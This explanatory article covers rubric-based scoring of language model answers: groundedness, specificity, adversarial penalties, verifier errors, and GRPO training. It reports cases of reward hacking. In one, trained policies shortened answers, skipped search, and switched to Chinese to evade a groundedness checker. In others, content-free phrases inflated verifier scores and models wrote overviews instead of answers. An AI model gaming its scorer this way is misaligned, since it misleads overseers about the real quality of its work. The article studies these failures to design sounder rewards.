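# Rubric-based scoring of language model outputs: groundedness, specificity, adversarial penalties and how such rubrics are gamed

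## How a rubric turns an answer into a score and a training signal

Rubric-based scoring grades a language model's answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. A person or another language model writes the rubric. A second model checks the answer against each item, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. Developers use the score to compare models, to pick the best of several drafts and, increasingly, to train models. Training needs the most care because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score, including ways that nobody anticipated.

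A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. A language model, or sometimes an ordinary program, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This is the verifier, though many papers call it a judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge, which forms an overall opinion, from a verifier, which has to look in more detail to confirm that something is correct.

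Some criteria apply to an answer's claims one at a time. A claim is a single statement that a reader could check on its own, and writing statements that stand on their own is harder than it looks. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for measuring the factuality of long texts, describes an older tool that split biographies into short statements but left the pronouns in. From a biography of Lanny Flaherty, the tool extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which a reader can't check without first finding out who "his" refers to.

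A real rubric makes the arithmetic concrete. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print one for a medical question: how much sodium bicarbonate should a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) receive in the first four hours? The reference answer works out a full deficit of 780 units and recommends giving only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

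| Criterion | Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's own figures | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids leaving out the danger of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

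The score is the combined weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria, here 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's figures and reads the base deficit correctly, but then recommends all 780 units at once, earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, a score of 0.38. The rubric is designed to give partial credit, but this means an answer containing hazardous advice can earn more than a third of the marks.

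### The three-criterion score

The rubric at the centre of what follows is much shorter, and its criteria stay the same for every question:

R = (G + S + (1 − A)) / 3

G is groundedness, how well a stated body of evidence supports the answer's claims. S is specificity, how much the claims give specific details relevant to the question. A is the adversarial rating, how much of the answer is misleading, aimed at influencing the grader, or otherwise unwanted. All three run from 0 to 1. Because a high A is bad, the formula reverses it before adding it.

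Suppose someone asks whether a new blood-pressure drug works, and the evidence provided is the report of one clinical trial. A careful answer makes five claims. The report supports four of them. The fifth claim, that the drug would work equally well in older patients, goes beyond what the trial studied, so on the simplest count G = 0.8. Four of the five claims give particulars, such as the dose and the size of the fall in blood pressure, while one says only that side effects were few, so S = 0.8. The answer doesn't mislead or address the grader, so A = 0. The score is therefore R = (0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.867.

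The reversed term has a precedent in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), where undesirable properties have negative weights and an answer earns the absolute value of the weight by avoiding the property. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the paper's formula reduces to R, except that it uses yes-or-no verdicts and R also allows values in between.

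Searches of preprint servers and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no study that validates these three criteria together. The closest rubric is a checklist in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split text into checkable claims. A claim scores zero unless it is one complete sentence with one verifiable proposition. The verifier then scores each remaining claim on whether a reader could find the right evidence from the claim alone (weight 0.40), whether the claim names things explicitly (0.30), whether it includes necessary qualifiers such as time and scope (0.15) and whether it avoids adding information that the original text lacks (0.15). Much of this amounts to specificity and groundedness, but the checklist has no adversarial term and grades extracted claims, not answers to a user's question. The evidence about R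 is therefore indirect and comes from studies of each criterion separately and studies of other rubrics.

### Where specificity and groundedness came from

Two of the criteria are older than rubric-based training. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged whether each reply from Google's chatbot Meena made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific.

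They added the second question, about specificity, because the first, about sense, was easy to game. To show this, they wrote GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But they rated none of GenericBot's replies specific, against 39% of DialoGPT's. A simple average of the two criteria correctly ranked DialoGPT higher, at 51% to GenericBot's 35%. However, raters agreed with one another only 66% of the time about specificity, compared with 76% about sense.

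LaMDA, a later Google dialogue model, kept specificity and added groundedness. To measure groundedness, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, took the responses that make claims about the outside world and calculated the percentage whose claims authoritative sources could support. A reply like "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it doesn't affect the score. The model scored 73.2% with access to a search tool. They also warned that a claim supported by a known source can still be inaccurate if the source is wrong.

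LaMDA also had a safety rating, a rough counterpart to the adversarial penalty. Thoppilan and colleagues reported safety and groundedness separately from specificity instead of averaging them, on the grounds that separate numbers made failures easier to trace and fix. Anyone who reports only R loses that advantage.

### How a rubric score differs from a preference score and an answer check

An exact answer check is a program that compares a final answer with the known one, or runs code against its tests. It is hard to fool, but it works only for questions with checkable answers. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check amounts to a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

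A learned preference score is a single number from a reward model, which learns from many thousands of comparisons to predict which of two answers people, or another model, would pick as better. The method works on any subject, but its weakness is that nobody writes the criteria down. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that developers lose fine control over what they reward, and that the reward model can learn to reward incidental features such as length or formatting.

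A rubric score is still a model's opinion in most cases, but each opinion concerns a stated requirement, and a person can read the verdicts and dispute them one by one. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, add two mathematical arguments in its favour. One is resolution. An exact check has two possible results, whereas three criteria on a five-point scale have 125 combinations, so the score can separate a poor answer from a half-good one. (With equal weights, as in R, those combinations collapse into 13 distinct totals, which is less impressive but still better than two.)

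Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that averaging reduces noise. If the verifier's errors on three criteria are independent and equally large, averaging them cuts the variance of the error to a third. They add that systematic or correlated errors do not average away. This probably matters a good deal for R, because the same verifier, with the same biases, would usually rate all three terms.

### What people do with the score

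The simplest use of a rubric is to compare models. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 clinical conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. Scoring a model's answers against these rubrics does not change the model.

Choosing among drafts relies more on the verifier. LaMDA discarded candidate replies that it predicted to be unsafe, then ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which sense counted three times as much as specificity or interest. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks for software agents, Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts from the whole public leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks, so a verifier that always recognised a success would reach that score. Ordinary verifiers that output a single whole-number score gave ties in 27% of comparisons, so Kwok and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability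 the verifier gave it. Choosing attempts this way solved 86.5% of the tasks.

A third possibility is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to make high-reward outputs more probable. Verifier errors do more damage here than in choosing among drafts. They affect selection only when a draft happens to trigger one, but training makes the answers that benefit from an error more common in the next round.

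Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. For example, if four answers about the blood-pressure trial score 0.867, 0.600, 0.500 and 0.433, the average is 0.600 and the results are about +1.62, 0, −0.61 and −1.01. The first answer, which is the careful one, becomes more likely, and the last two become less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group average instead. A further term penalises the policy for drifting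 too far from a reference copy of itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only an answer's score relative to others from the same prompt matters. The 1 in (1 − A) therefore makes no difference to GRPO, since a constant added to every score cancels when the average is subtracted. A group in which every answer scores the same also provides no training signal.

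### Rubrics as rewards

Developers trained models with written principles before they used prompt-specific rubrics. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace these rubrics back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which one fixed set of principles guided a model's feedback on every prompt. In 2025, two projects gave each prompt its own rubric.

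Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts for *Rubrics as Rewards*. A strong language model wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini checked them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. For comparison, the team trained some models on a plain 1 to 10 rating with no rubric, and one on a generic rubric that used the same items for every prompt, such as "response is concise". The generic rubric is the closest design to R, and it did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics.

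The other project, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), covered 130,000 instructions from real users. A large model read answers of varying quality, wrote yes-or-no questions to catch their failures, and rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. The verifier scored every question 25 times, and the method averaged the scores. If a program could test a question exactly, such as whether the text contains three commas, the average also included the program's result. The method used the weighted total only to pick the better of two answers, then trained the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimization, a simpler technique.

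In early experiments, models trained on the checklists sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added one full-weight item to every checklist to check whether the response addresses the request directly and without padding.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the score that training raises as a stand-in for the quality people want. The two can match in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked exactly. Elsewhere they differ, and Mahmoud and colleagues write that "rubric-based rewards remain proxy objectives". Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward without raising the intended quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the intended quality must fall. The wider definition suits rubrics better, because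 a training run that raises only the score has failed even if quality stays the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the gap. First, the verifier may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet. In the blood-pressure example, it might count a claim as supported when the passage is on the right topic but does not support the claim, which would raise G. Second, the verifier may score every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. An answer could be fully grounded, specific and free of tricks, but never mention the trial's most serious side effect. R has no term for completeness, so that answer scores a perfect 1 unless the verifier treats the omission as misleading.

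Telling verifier errors from holes in the rubric takes some care, because nobody can measure true quality directly. Mahmoud and colleagues rescore the same answers with a panel of three stronger models from different developers, which they treat as a better reference but not as the truth. The panel applies the same rubric and formula, so a gap between its score and the training score points to a verifier error, but the panel cannot expose holes in the rubric. To look for those, the researchers use rubric-free judges, which are models that compare answers for overall quality without seeing the rubric.

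## Groundedness: whether the evidence supports each claim

In the blood-pressure example, G was 0.8 because the trial report supported four of the five claims. A groundedness score depends on which evidence the scoring method uses, how it divides an answer into claims, and how it scores an answer that makes none. Methods differ on all three, so two groundedness scores of 0.8 may not measure the same thing.

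### Three meanings of "grounded"

People call a claim grounded when the supplied source supports it, when any source found by searching supports it, or when it is true. A claim that meets one of these standards often meets the others, but not always.

Suppose the answer correctly says that regulators approved the drug last spring, but the trial report predates the approval. A verifier limited to the report must mark the claim unsupported, while one with a search engine would find the announcement and accept it.

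Suppose the report misprints the fall in blood pressure as 21 points when the trial found 12, and the answer copies the 21. The claim is then false, even though the report fully supports it. A search may not reveal the error, since other pages may have copied it.

Suppose an answer says that a drug prevents strokes and cites a real paper that measured only blood pressure. A verifier that reads only the cited paper will reject the sentence, but one that runs its own search may find another trial that did count strokes and accept the sentence despite its bad citation.

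| Claim | Does the supplied or cited source support it? | Does anything retrievable support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but missing from the source | No | Yes, if the search finds it | Yes |
| False, but copied faithfully | Yes | Often | No |
| Real citation that doesn't support the sentence | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found similar cases when they checked chatbot biographies against Wikipedia for *FActScore*. Perplexity, a chatbot with a search engine, wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper Românul. Annotators marked this unsupported because Arbore's own page doesn't mention it, although the page about Românul does. Perplexity also wrote that one film had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for best new director. It took this claim from Wikipedia, but a table there lists only one such award. Perplexity's citations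 had almost no correlation with factual precision, so they were little help in spotting errors.

Min and colleagues chose to measure whether a given source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. They reasoned that sources conflict, and that what matters is whether a source the reader trusts backs the claim. G follows the same approach. This makes each verdict easier to dispute, since anyone can check the source, but an answer with a G of 1 may still be false.

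A verifier can also shift from judging whether the evidence supports a claim to judging whether the claim is true, without anyone noticing. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave a GPT model Wikipedia articles, some doctored to support a false claim, and asked it to score how consistent various summaries were with them. With genuine articles, the model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one only 0.2% of the time. With doctored articles, where the unsupported summary happened to be true, this rose to about 3%. That is still rare, but it suggests that the model was partly judging truth, though it was told to judge support.

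### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore set the pattern that most later methods follow. Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and had annotators check every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the supported share:

score = number of supported claims / number of claims

Groundedness is graded claim by claim because whole sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. Grading whole sentences would require a "partly supported" label, which is a subjective judgement, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes.

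InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, which estimated a chatbot's overall score to within 2%. That accuracy applies to an average over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Training needs an accurate score for each answer, which is harder to produce.

The first step, splitting, requires deciding what counts as a claim. FActScore treats every statement as checkable and equally important, which suits biographies but not answers that contain opinions or advice. The later VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes these as single events or states, with the details needed to identify them, and excludes opinions, hypotheticals, advice and instructions. In the human evaluation for *VERISCORE*,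 which covered eight kinds of writing, people found its claims more sensible than those from earlier tools. But this approach leaves some of the most consequential content unchecked. "Double the dose if you feel dizzy" is an instruction, so it wouldn't affect the score. Equal weighting has a similar problem, since a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong hospital name.

Next, each claim has to make sense on its own, which means replacing pronouns and vague references with names. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a language model to remove those that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The filter removed about 42% of the examples. Rewriting claims can introduce errors. If the tool replaces "it" with the name of the wrong drug, the verifier will check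 a claim that isn't in the answer.

Retrieval comes third, unless the user has supplied a source short enough to read whole. A search that misses the right page makes a supported claim look unsupported, as happened with Arbore, and so does a limit on how much text the verifier reads. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found that their software was cutting the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which left only a sentence or two. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims that one of their checkers labelled supported from 0% to 35.7%.

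The verifier then labels each claim. Some verifiers use two labels, supported and unsupported, while others separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address. With only two labels, both kinds are penalized equally. Small differences in wording can change the label. For example, Perplexity called the baseball player Eric Hacker the league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia has Pitcher of the Week. Human annotators also mislabel claims. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of the Perplexity claims that annotators had marked unsupported, they attributed 10% to annotator error.

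The last step is to divide the number of supported claims by the total, which still involves choices, such as how to count refusals. FActScore leaves out prompts that the chatbot declines to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of prompts, and counting these as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%. The supported share also doesn't measure how much an answer says, so a chatbot can raise it by saying less.

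VeriScore addresses this by combining the supported share, P, with a measure of quantity, R_K. In the version that Rajendhran and colleagues give, R_K is the number of claims divided by K, the median number across answers, with a ceiling of 1. The final score is

F1 = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

and it is 0 if no claim is supported. With K = 20, an answer that makes a single supported claim has a perfect P but scores only 0.10. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores 0.89.

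As printed, though, this formula can reward padding. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.67. Adding four unsupported claims lowers P to 0.71 but raises R_K from 0.5 to 0.7, so the score rises to 0.71. Counting only supported claims in R_K would fix this by lowering the padded answer's score to 0.59. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, comes closer to this fix by setting K to the median number of supported claims.

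### Faster verifiers and faulty benchmarks

Checking claims one at a time is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues estimate that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes around 100 seconds. A training run that compares 16 answers to each prompt, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, would need about 960 calls and searches per prompt. Rajendhran and colleagues propose an alternative, VeriFastScore, which runs a search for each sentence of the answer and then uses a small fine-tuned model to extract and label all the claims in one call.

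VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and their scores have a correlation of 0.80. Agreement on individual claims is weaker. Only 66% of VeriScore's claims appeared in VeriFastScore's output with the same label, while 17.6% had a different label and 15% were missing. VeriFastScore may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but it is riskier to use in training.

The verifier in *DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) plans its own search queries, summarises what it finds, and passes the summary to a component that gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Huang, Yang and Arase tested it on questions with three candidate answers each, measuring how often a verifier gave its top score to the most factual answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DiVA did so for 88.4% of simple questions and 79.9% of questions that need several facts. FActScore with GPT-4 did so for 72.6% and 71.5%.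 The comparison somewhat favours DiVA, since every question had a single correct answer and FActScore was designed for long texts. The three annotators who checked the rankings agreed with one another only 64.8% of the time, so grading degrees of factuality is hard for people as well.

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on benchmarks of human-labelled claims, but some of those labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues ran four strong models on 1,749 filtered examples and selected the cases where a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three further automated checks. They then read the resulting 344 examples, spending about four minutes on each. The original label was wrong in 117, the answer was debatable in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

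In many debatable cases, the verdict depends on how much outside knowledge a verifier may use. In one example, the document calls a football club "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that this is a nickname for Manchester United will say the document supports the statement, but a reader who doesn't may say it does not.

These problems affected how the verifiers ranked. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine on the original data and fifth once the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable examples. OpenAI's larger model o1 moved from third to second. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved its accuracy further and put it ahead of every other model tested.

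The wrong and debatable labels together make up about 16% of the 1,749 examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. Their sample could contain more errors than they found, since they didn't inspect examples where all four models agreed with the human label. It could also contain fewer, because they were judging the models' written reasoning, which may have swayed them.

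### Answers that make no claims

An answer with no claims is vacuously grounded, because it contains nothing unsupported. The share of its claims that are supported is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so someone has to choose a value for this case.

R depends on how G is set for an answer that makes no claims. The reply "That's an interesting question about an important drug" makes none, so S = 0, and it doesn't mislead, so A = 0. If such an answer counts as fully grounded, then R = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. In the earlier training example, where four answers scored 0.867, 0.600, 0.500 and 0.433, this reply would have come second. If G is set to 0 instead, the reply scores 0.333 and comes last.

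Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), who work at the job site Indeed, describe in *VERDI* a rubric for grading generated text about job applicants. The first criterion, a presence gate, checks whether the text makes any factual claims about the applicant. The second checks whether those claims are accurate. The verifier lists each claim, looks for evidence in the résumé and labels the claim verified, fabricated or not found. The text fails if any claim is fabricated. A text with no claims passes the second criterion because there is "nothing to be inaccurate about", but the presence gate records that it made none.

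The gate detects when a text makes no claims, but such a text can still earn credit for accuracy, depending on how the verdicts are combined. For R, the simplest rule would be to set G to 0 whenever the gate finds no claims. The gate can also wrongly report that there are no claims, and a system that relies on it will then skip the accuracy check. Qi and colleagues therefore had the verifier look for claims again as part of that check. Together with the claim-by-claim procedure, this raised agreement with human labels on the accuracy criterion from 80.5% to 88.1%.

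Setting G to 0 need not be unfair to an answer that admits the evidence is missing, because the answer can state what is missing. "The report gives no results for patients over 75" is a claim that a verifier can check by reading the report. A bare "I don't know" contains no such claim, so it would still score zero.

A presence gate does nothing about answers that make a single safe claim. "The trial tested a 50 mg dose" is supported and specific, so G and S are both 1, and R gives it full marks. Both terms are shares of the claims an answer makes, so neither rewards making more of them, as VeriScore's quantity term does. (Vague or irrelevant claims that happen to be true are a related problem, which belongs with specificity.)

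### Phrases and rewordings that fool verifiers

A verifier can also rate a claim as supported when it isn't. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this on automatic metrics that score how well a summary matches its source. They found word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and built two phrases with no factual content: the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

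Replacing an entire summary with one of these phrases raised the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the six metrics. Adding a phrase to the end of an existing summary raised it by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, which the researchers chose for effect, the score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after "The document discusses" was added to the end.

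The four metrics were small specialised models, including MiniCheck. The phrases barely affected the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the same summaries from a written prompt. This is a problem for training, where developers have a financial reason to use small verifiers. A method that first extracts verifiable claims would probably discard a fragment like "the document discusses", though the study didn't include such a method.

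In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) tested subtler changes by having GPT-4o convert a claim into a diagram of its meaning, alter one part of the diagram and turn the result back into a sentence. Some changes, such as adding a topic or a mild hedge, should not affect the verdict, while others, such as inserting "not", "hardly" or an expression of doubt, should reverse it. The final test set has 200 claims, which the researchers corrected by hand.

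The models did much worse when a change to the claim should have reversed the verdict. GPT-4o was right on 90% of the hedged claims whose verdict should have stayed the same, but on only 50% of those whose verdict should have flipped, no better than guessing between the two possible verdicts. It was right 53% of the time when adverbs reversed a claim's meaning.

Training that included altered claims raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across the types of change from 76.3% to 85.0%, compared with 78.4% after training on ordinary claims alone. On claims altered with words like "hardly", training that included altered claims raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, while training on ordinary claims alone lowered it to 55%.

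These figures are rough because most types of change had only 20 claims, so one claim is worth five percentage points. The correct verdict is also debatable in some cases. One change adds "according to industry insiders" to a claim, and the verdict is supposed to stay the same. But if the evidence never mentions insiders, a strict verifier has good reason to reject the new version. Labels were a bigger problem in the automatically generated data. People agreed with GPT-4o's label for 23 of 24 claims whose verdict should have stayed the same, but for only 13 of 33 whose verdict should have flipped. Dhole and colleagues made the hand-corrected set for this reason.

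### A medical study of groundedness checkers as rewards

All of these tests used text that already existed. Ji and colleagues studied what happens when a groundedness checker supplies part of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions by searching a library of medical texts. The training algorithm was GRPO. The reward was

reward = base × (1 + φ) + penalty

where the base measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer, with some credit for length, and the penalty is zero or negative and punishes badly formatted answers. The checker supplies φ by averaging over an answer's claims. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral claim (one that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts) counts 0, and a contradicted claim counts −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The researchers kept the rest of the system fixed and compared four checkers.

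One checker was an 8-billion-parameter medical language model that chose between the labels by comparing the probabilities it gave them. It labelled over 97% of claims neutral, regardless of the evidence. This made φ practically zero for every answer, so the checker contributed nothing to training. Poor claim splitting and the shortened evidence passages described earlier caused part of this bias, but some of it remained after the researchers fixed both. An accuracy test would not have revealed the bias, because the same model had reached 81.2% accuracy in earlier work, after extra training for the task.

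GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger checker. It marked 86.1% of claims as supported, but the policy learned to exploit it by giving shorter answers, since fewer claims meant fewer chances to be contradicted. The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, one model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim in this answer and marked it as supported.

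Each repair led to a new problem. A penalty for very short answers brought the average length back up to 216 characters, but 98% of answers then involved no search, and the policy relied on knowledge stored in its weights. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers became short again. The researchers next limited searches and turns based on each question's apparent difficulty, and the policy began writing 64.4% of its answers in Chinese. The checker's prompt was written for English, so the checker was less likely to mark Chinese answers as contradicted. An instruction to answer in English ended this.

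The third checker, a small classifier trained on clinical text, classified 54% of claims as supported, and the policy trained with it showed none of these shortcuts. That policy's answers were also slightly closer to physician-written references, with a BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) of 0.600, against 0.591 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. The untrained model scored 0.538. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate checker trains a better model than a strong one.

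The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers trained each version only once and concede that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. With all the repairs in place, the GPT-4o-mini version reached 0.601. The policy trained with the useless checker scored 0.599, almost as high as the best, so most of the improvement over the untrained model can't have come from rewarding groundedness. The researchers attribute it to the training setup, which taught the policy to produce well-formed answers. The paper is also inconsistent about which checker produced the support rates, so the 54% and 86.1% may not be comparable.

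Repeating parts of the experiment on other models gave mixed results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the useless checker did best, at 0.597, ahead of the clinical classifier at 0.521 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.437. On Qwen3-4B, the clinical classifier called 85.3% of claims supported, which made it a strong checker by the researchers' definition, yet the shortcuts didn't appear. Whether a checker counts as moderate or strong therefore depends on the model it is training, and can't be determined in advance from the checker alone.

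The study gives good reason to check a checker's verdicts on the policy's own answers during training before trusting the checker's benchmark accuracy. It also documents in detail how one model exploited one groundedness reward. But it covers a single field, uses small models and has no human ratings of the answers, so it can't show that moderate checkers are better in general.

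## Specificity: whether a claim says enough to be useful or wrong

An answer can earn a perfect groundedness score by making claims so vague that nothing could contradict them. The specificity criterion, S, is meant to lower the score of such answers.

### A ladder of claims about one fact

Suppose the report on the blood-pressure trial records that 61 of the 240 patients who took the drug dropped out before week 12. An answer could convey this at several levels of detail:

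1. The trial had limitations.
2. Some patients dropped out.
3. Some patients who took the drug dropped out.
4. About a quarter of the patients who took the drug dropped out.
5. Of the 240 patients who took the drug, 61 dropped out before week 12.

Each statement follows, at least roughly, from the one below it, so the chance of being right can only stay the same or fall further down the list. Almost any trial report supports the first statement, so it gives the reader almost no information. The fifth is false if the real number was 62, but a reader can look it up and compare it with the placebo group.

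A specific claim is also harder to confirm when it is true, because the verifier has to find a passage that covers every part of it. *VERISCORE* notes that long, complex claims are likely to receive an inconclusive verdict.

Philosophers describe specificity in terms of possible worlds. The more precise a claim is, the smaller the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, used this idea to make models vaguer on purpose. They had a small Llama model answer hard factual questions 100 times each, then had GPT-4o write progressively broader claims that covered more of those answers. Average accuracy rose as the claims became broader.

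They also trained a model to rewrite claims to suit a requested level of confidence. The model kept the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it kept the full date at the lowest level and only the year at a middle one. At a higher level it wrote that Díaz was "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to refute but too vague to be useful.

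One way to put a number on specificity is to count how many things a claim could describe. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, define the information in a claim c as

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "Alan Turing was born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. "Is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. The measure depends on what Wikidata records, and it ignores truth, so a false claim that Turing was born in another city of similar size would score about the same.

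### Length, number of claims, relevance and informativeness

People often use other properties as stand-ins for specificity, but each can be high when specificity is low, and vice versa. The examples below assume the user asked whether the blood-pressure drug works.

| Property | High, though the answer is vague | Low, though the answer is specific |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three paragraphs on why trials matter | "61 of 240 dropped out" |
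| Number of claims | Ten remarks that the drug has effects | One exact dropout figure |
| Relevance | "The drug helps some people" | "The sponsor's office is at 14 Mill Street" |
| Informativeness (telling readers what they couldn't have guessed) | "The trial ended badly" | "Each patient had one heart" |

The definition of S requires the particulars to be relevant to the question. A verifier that checks only for names, dates and numbers will wrongly credit the address on Mill Street.

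Length is the most tempting stand-in for specificity because it is easy to measure, but rewarding it can lower groundedness. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers have a smaller share of correct claims. It tested three explanations and concluded that the main one is exhaustion, in which the model uses up the facts it recalls reliably and continues with ones it recalls less reliably.

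### Why neither score works alone

If the reward were groundedness (G) alone, a policy uncertain of the dropout figure would do better to write "some patients dropped out" than to give a number, and best to omit the subject. Rewarding only specificity (S) would instead favor writing "61 of 240", even when the number was a guess.

Averaging the two, as R does, only partly solves this. In an answer with one claim and no adversarial content, a true but vague claim gives G = 1 and S = 0, so R = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. An invented exact figure gives G = 0 and S = 1, so R is again 0.667. If the invented figure has any chance of being right or of getting past the verifier, its expected score is higher than the vague claim's. The same holds in longer answers, where making one of n claims exact raises S by 1/n and lowers G by at most 1/n. A policy trained on R would therefore learn to guess, unless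 the verifier also treats invented details as misleading and raises A.

The remedy is to count a claim towards S only if it is specific and supported. An exact claim with probability p of being supported then has an expected score of (1 + 2p) / 3, which is higher than the safe vague claim's score only when p is above one half.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version of this rule in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. They call a claim overcommitted if the evidence doesn't support it at the level of detail given. A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in a vaguer form, an omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. If the vaguer form is certain to be supported, the original form has a higher expected score only when its chance of being supported is above 80%.

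Their system edits finished drafts by keeping each claim, replacing it with a vaguer one or deleting it, according to how well the evidence appears to support it. They ran it on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in reply to 2,280 prompts:

| Policy | Share of remaining claims supported | Specificity kept | Average score per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
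| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Delete or make vaguer | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

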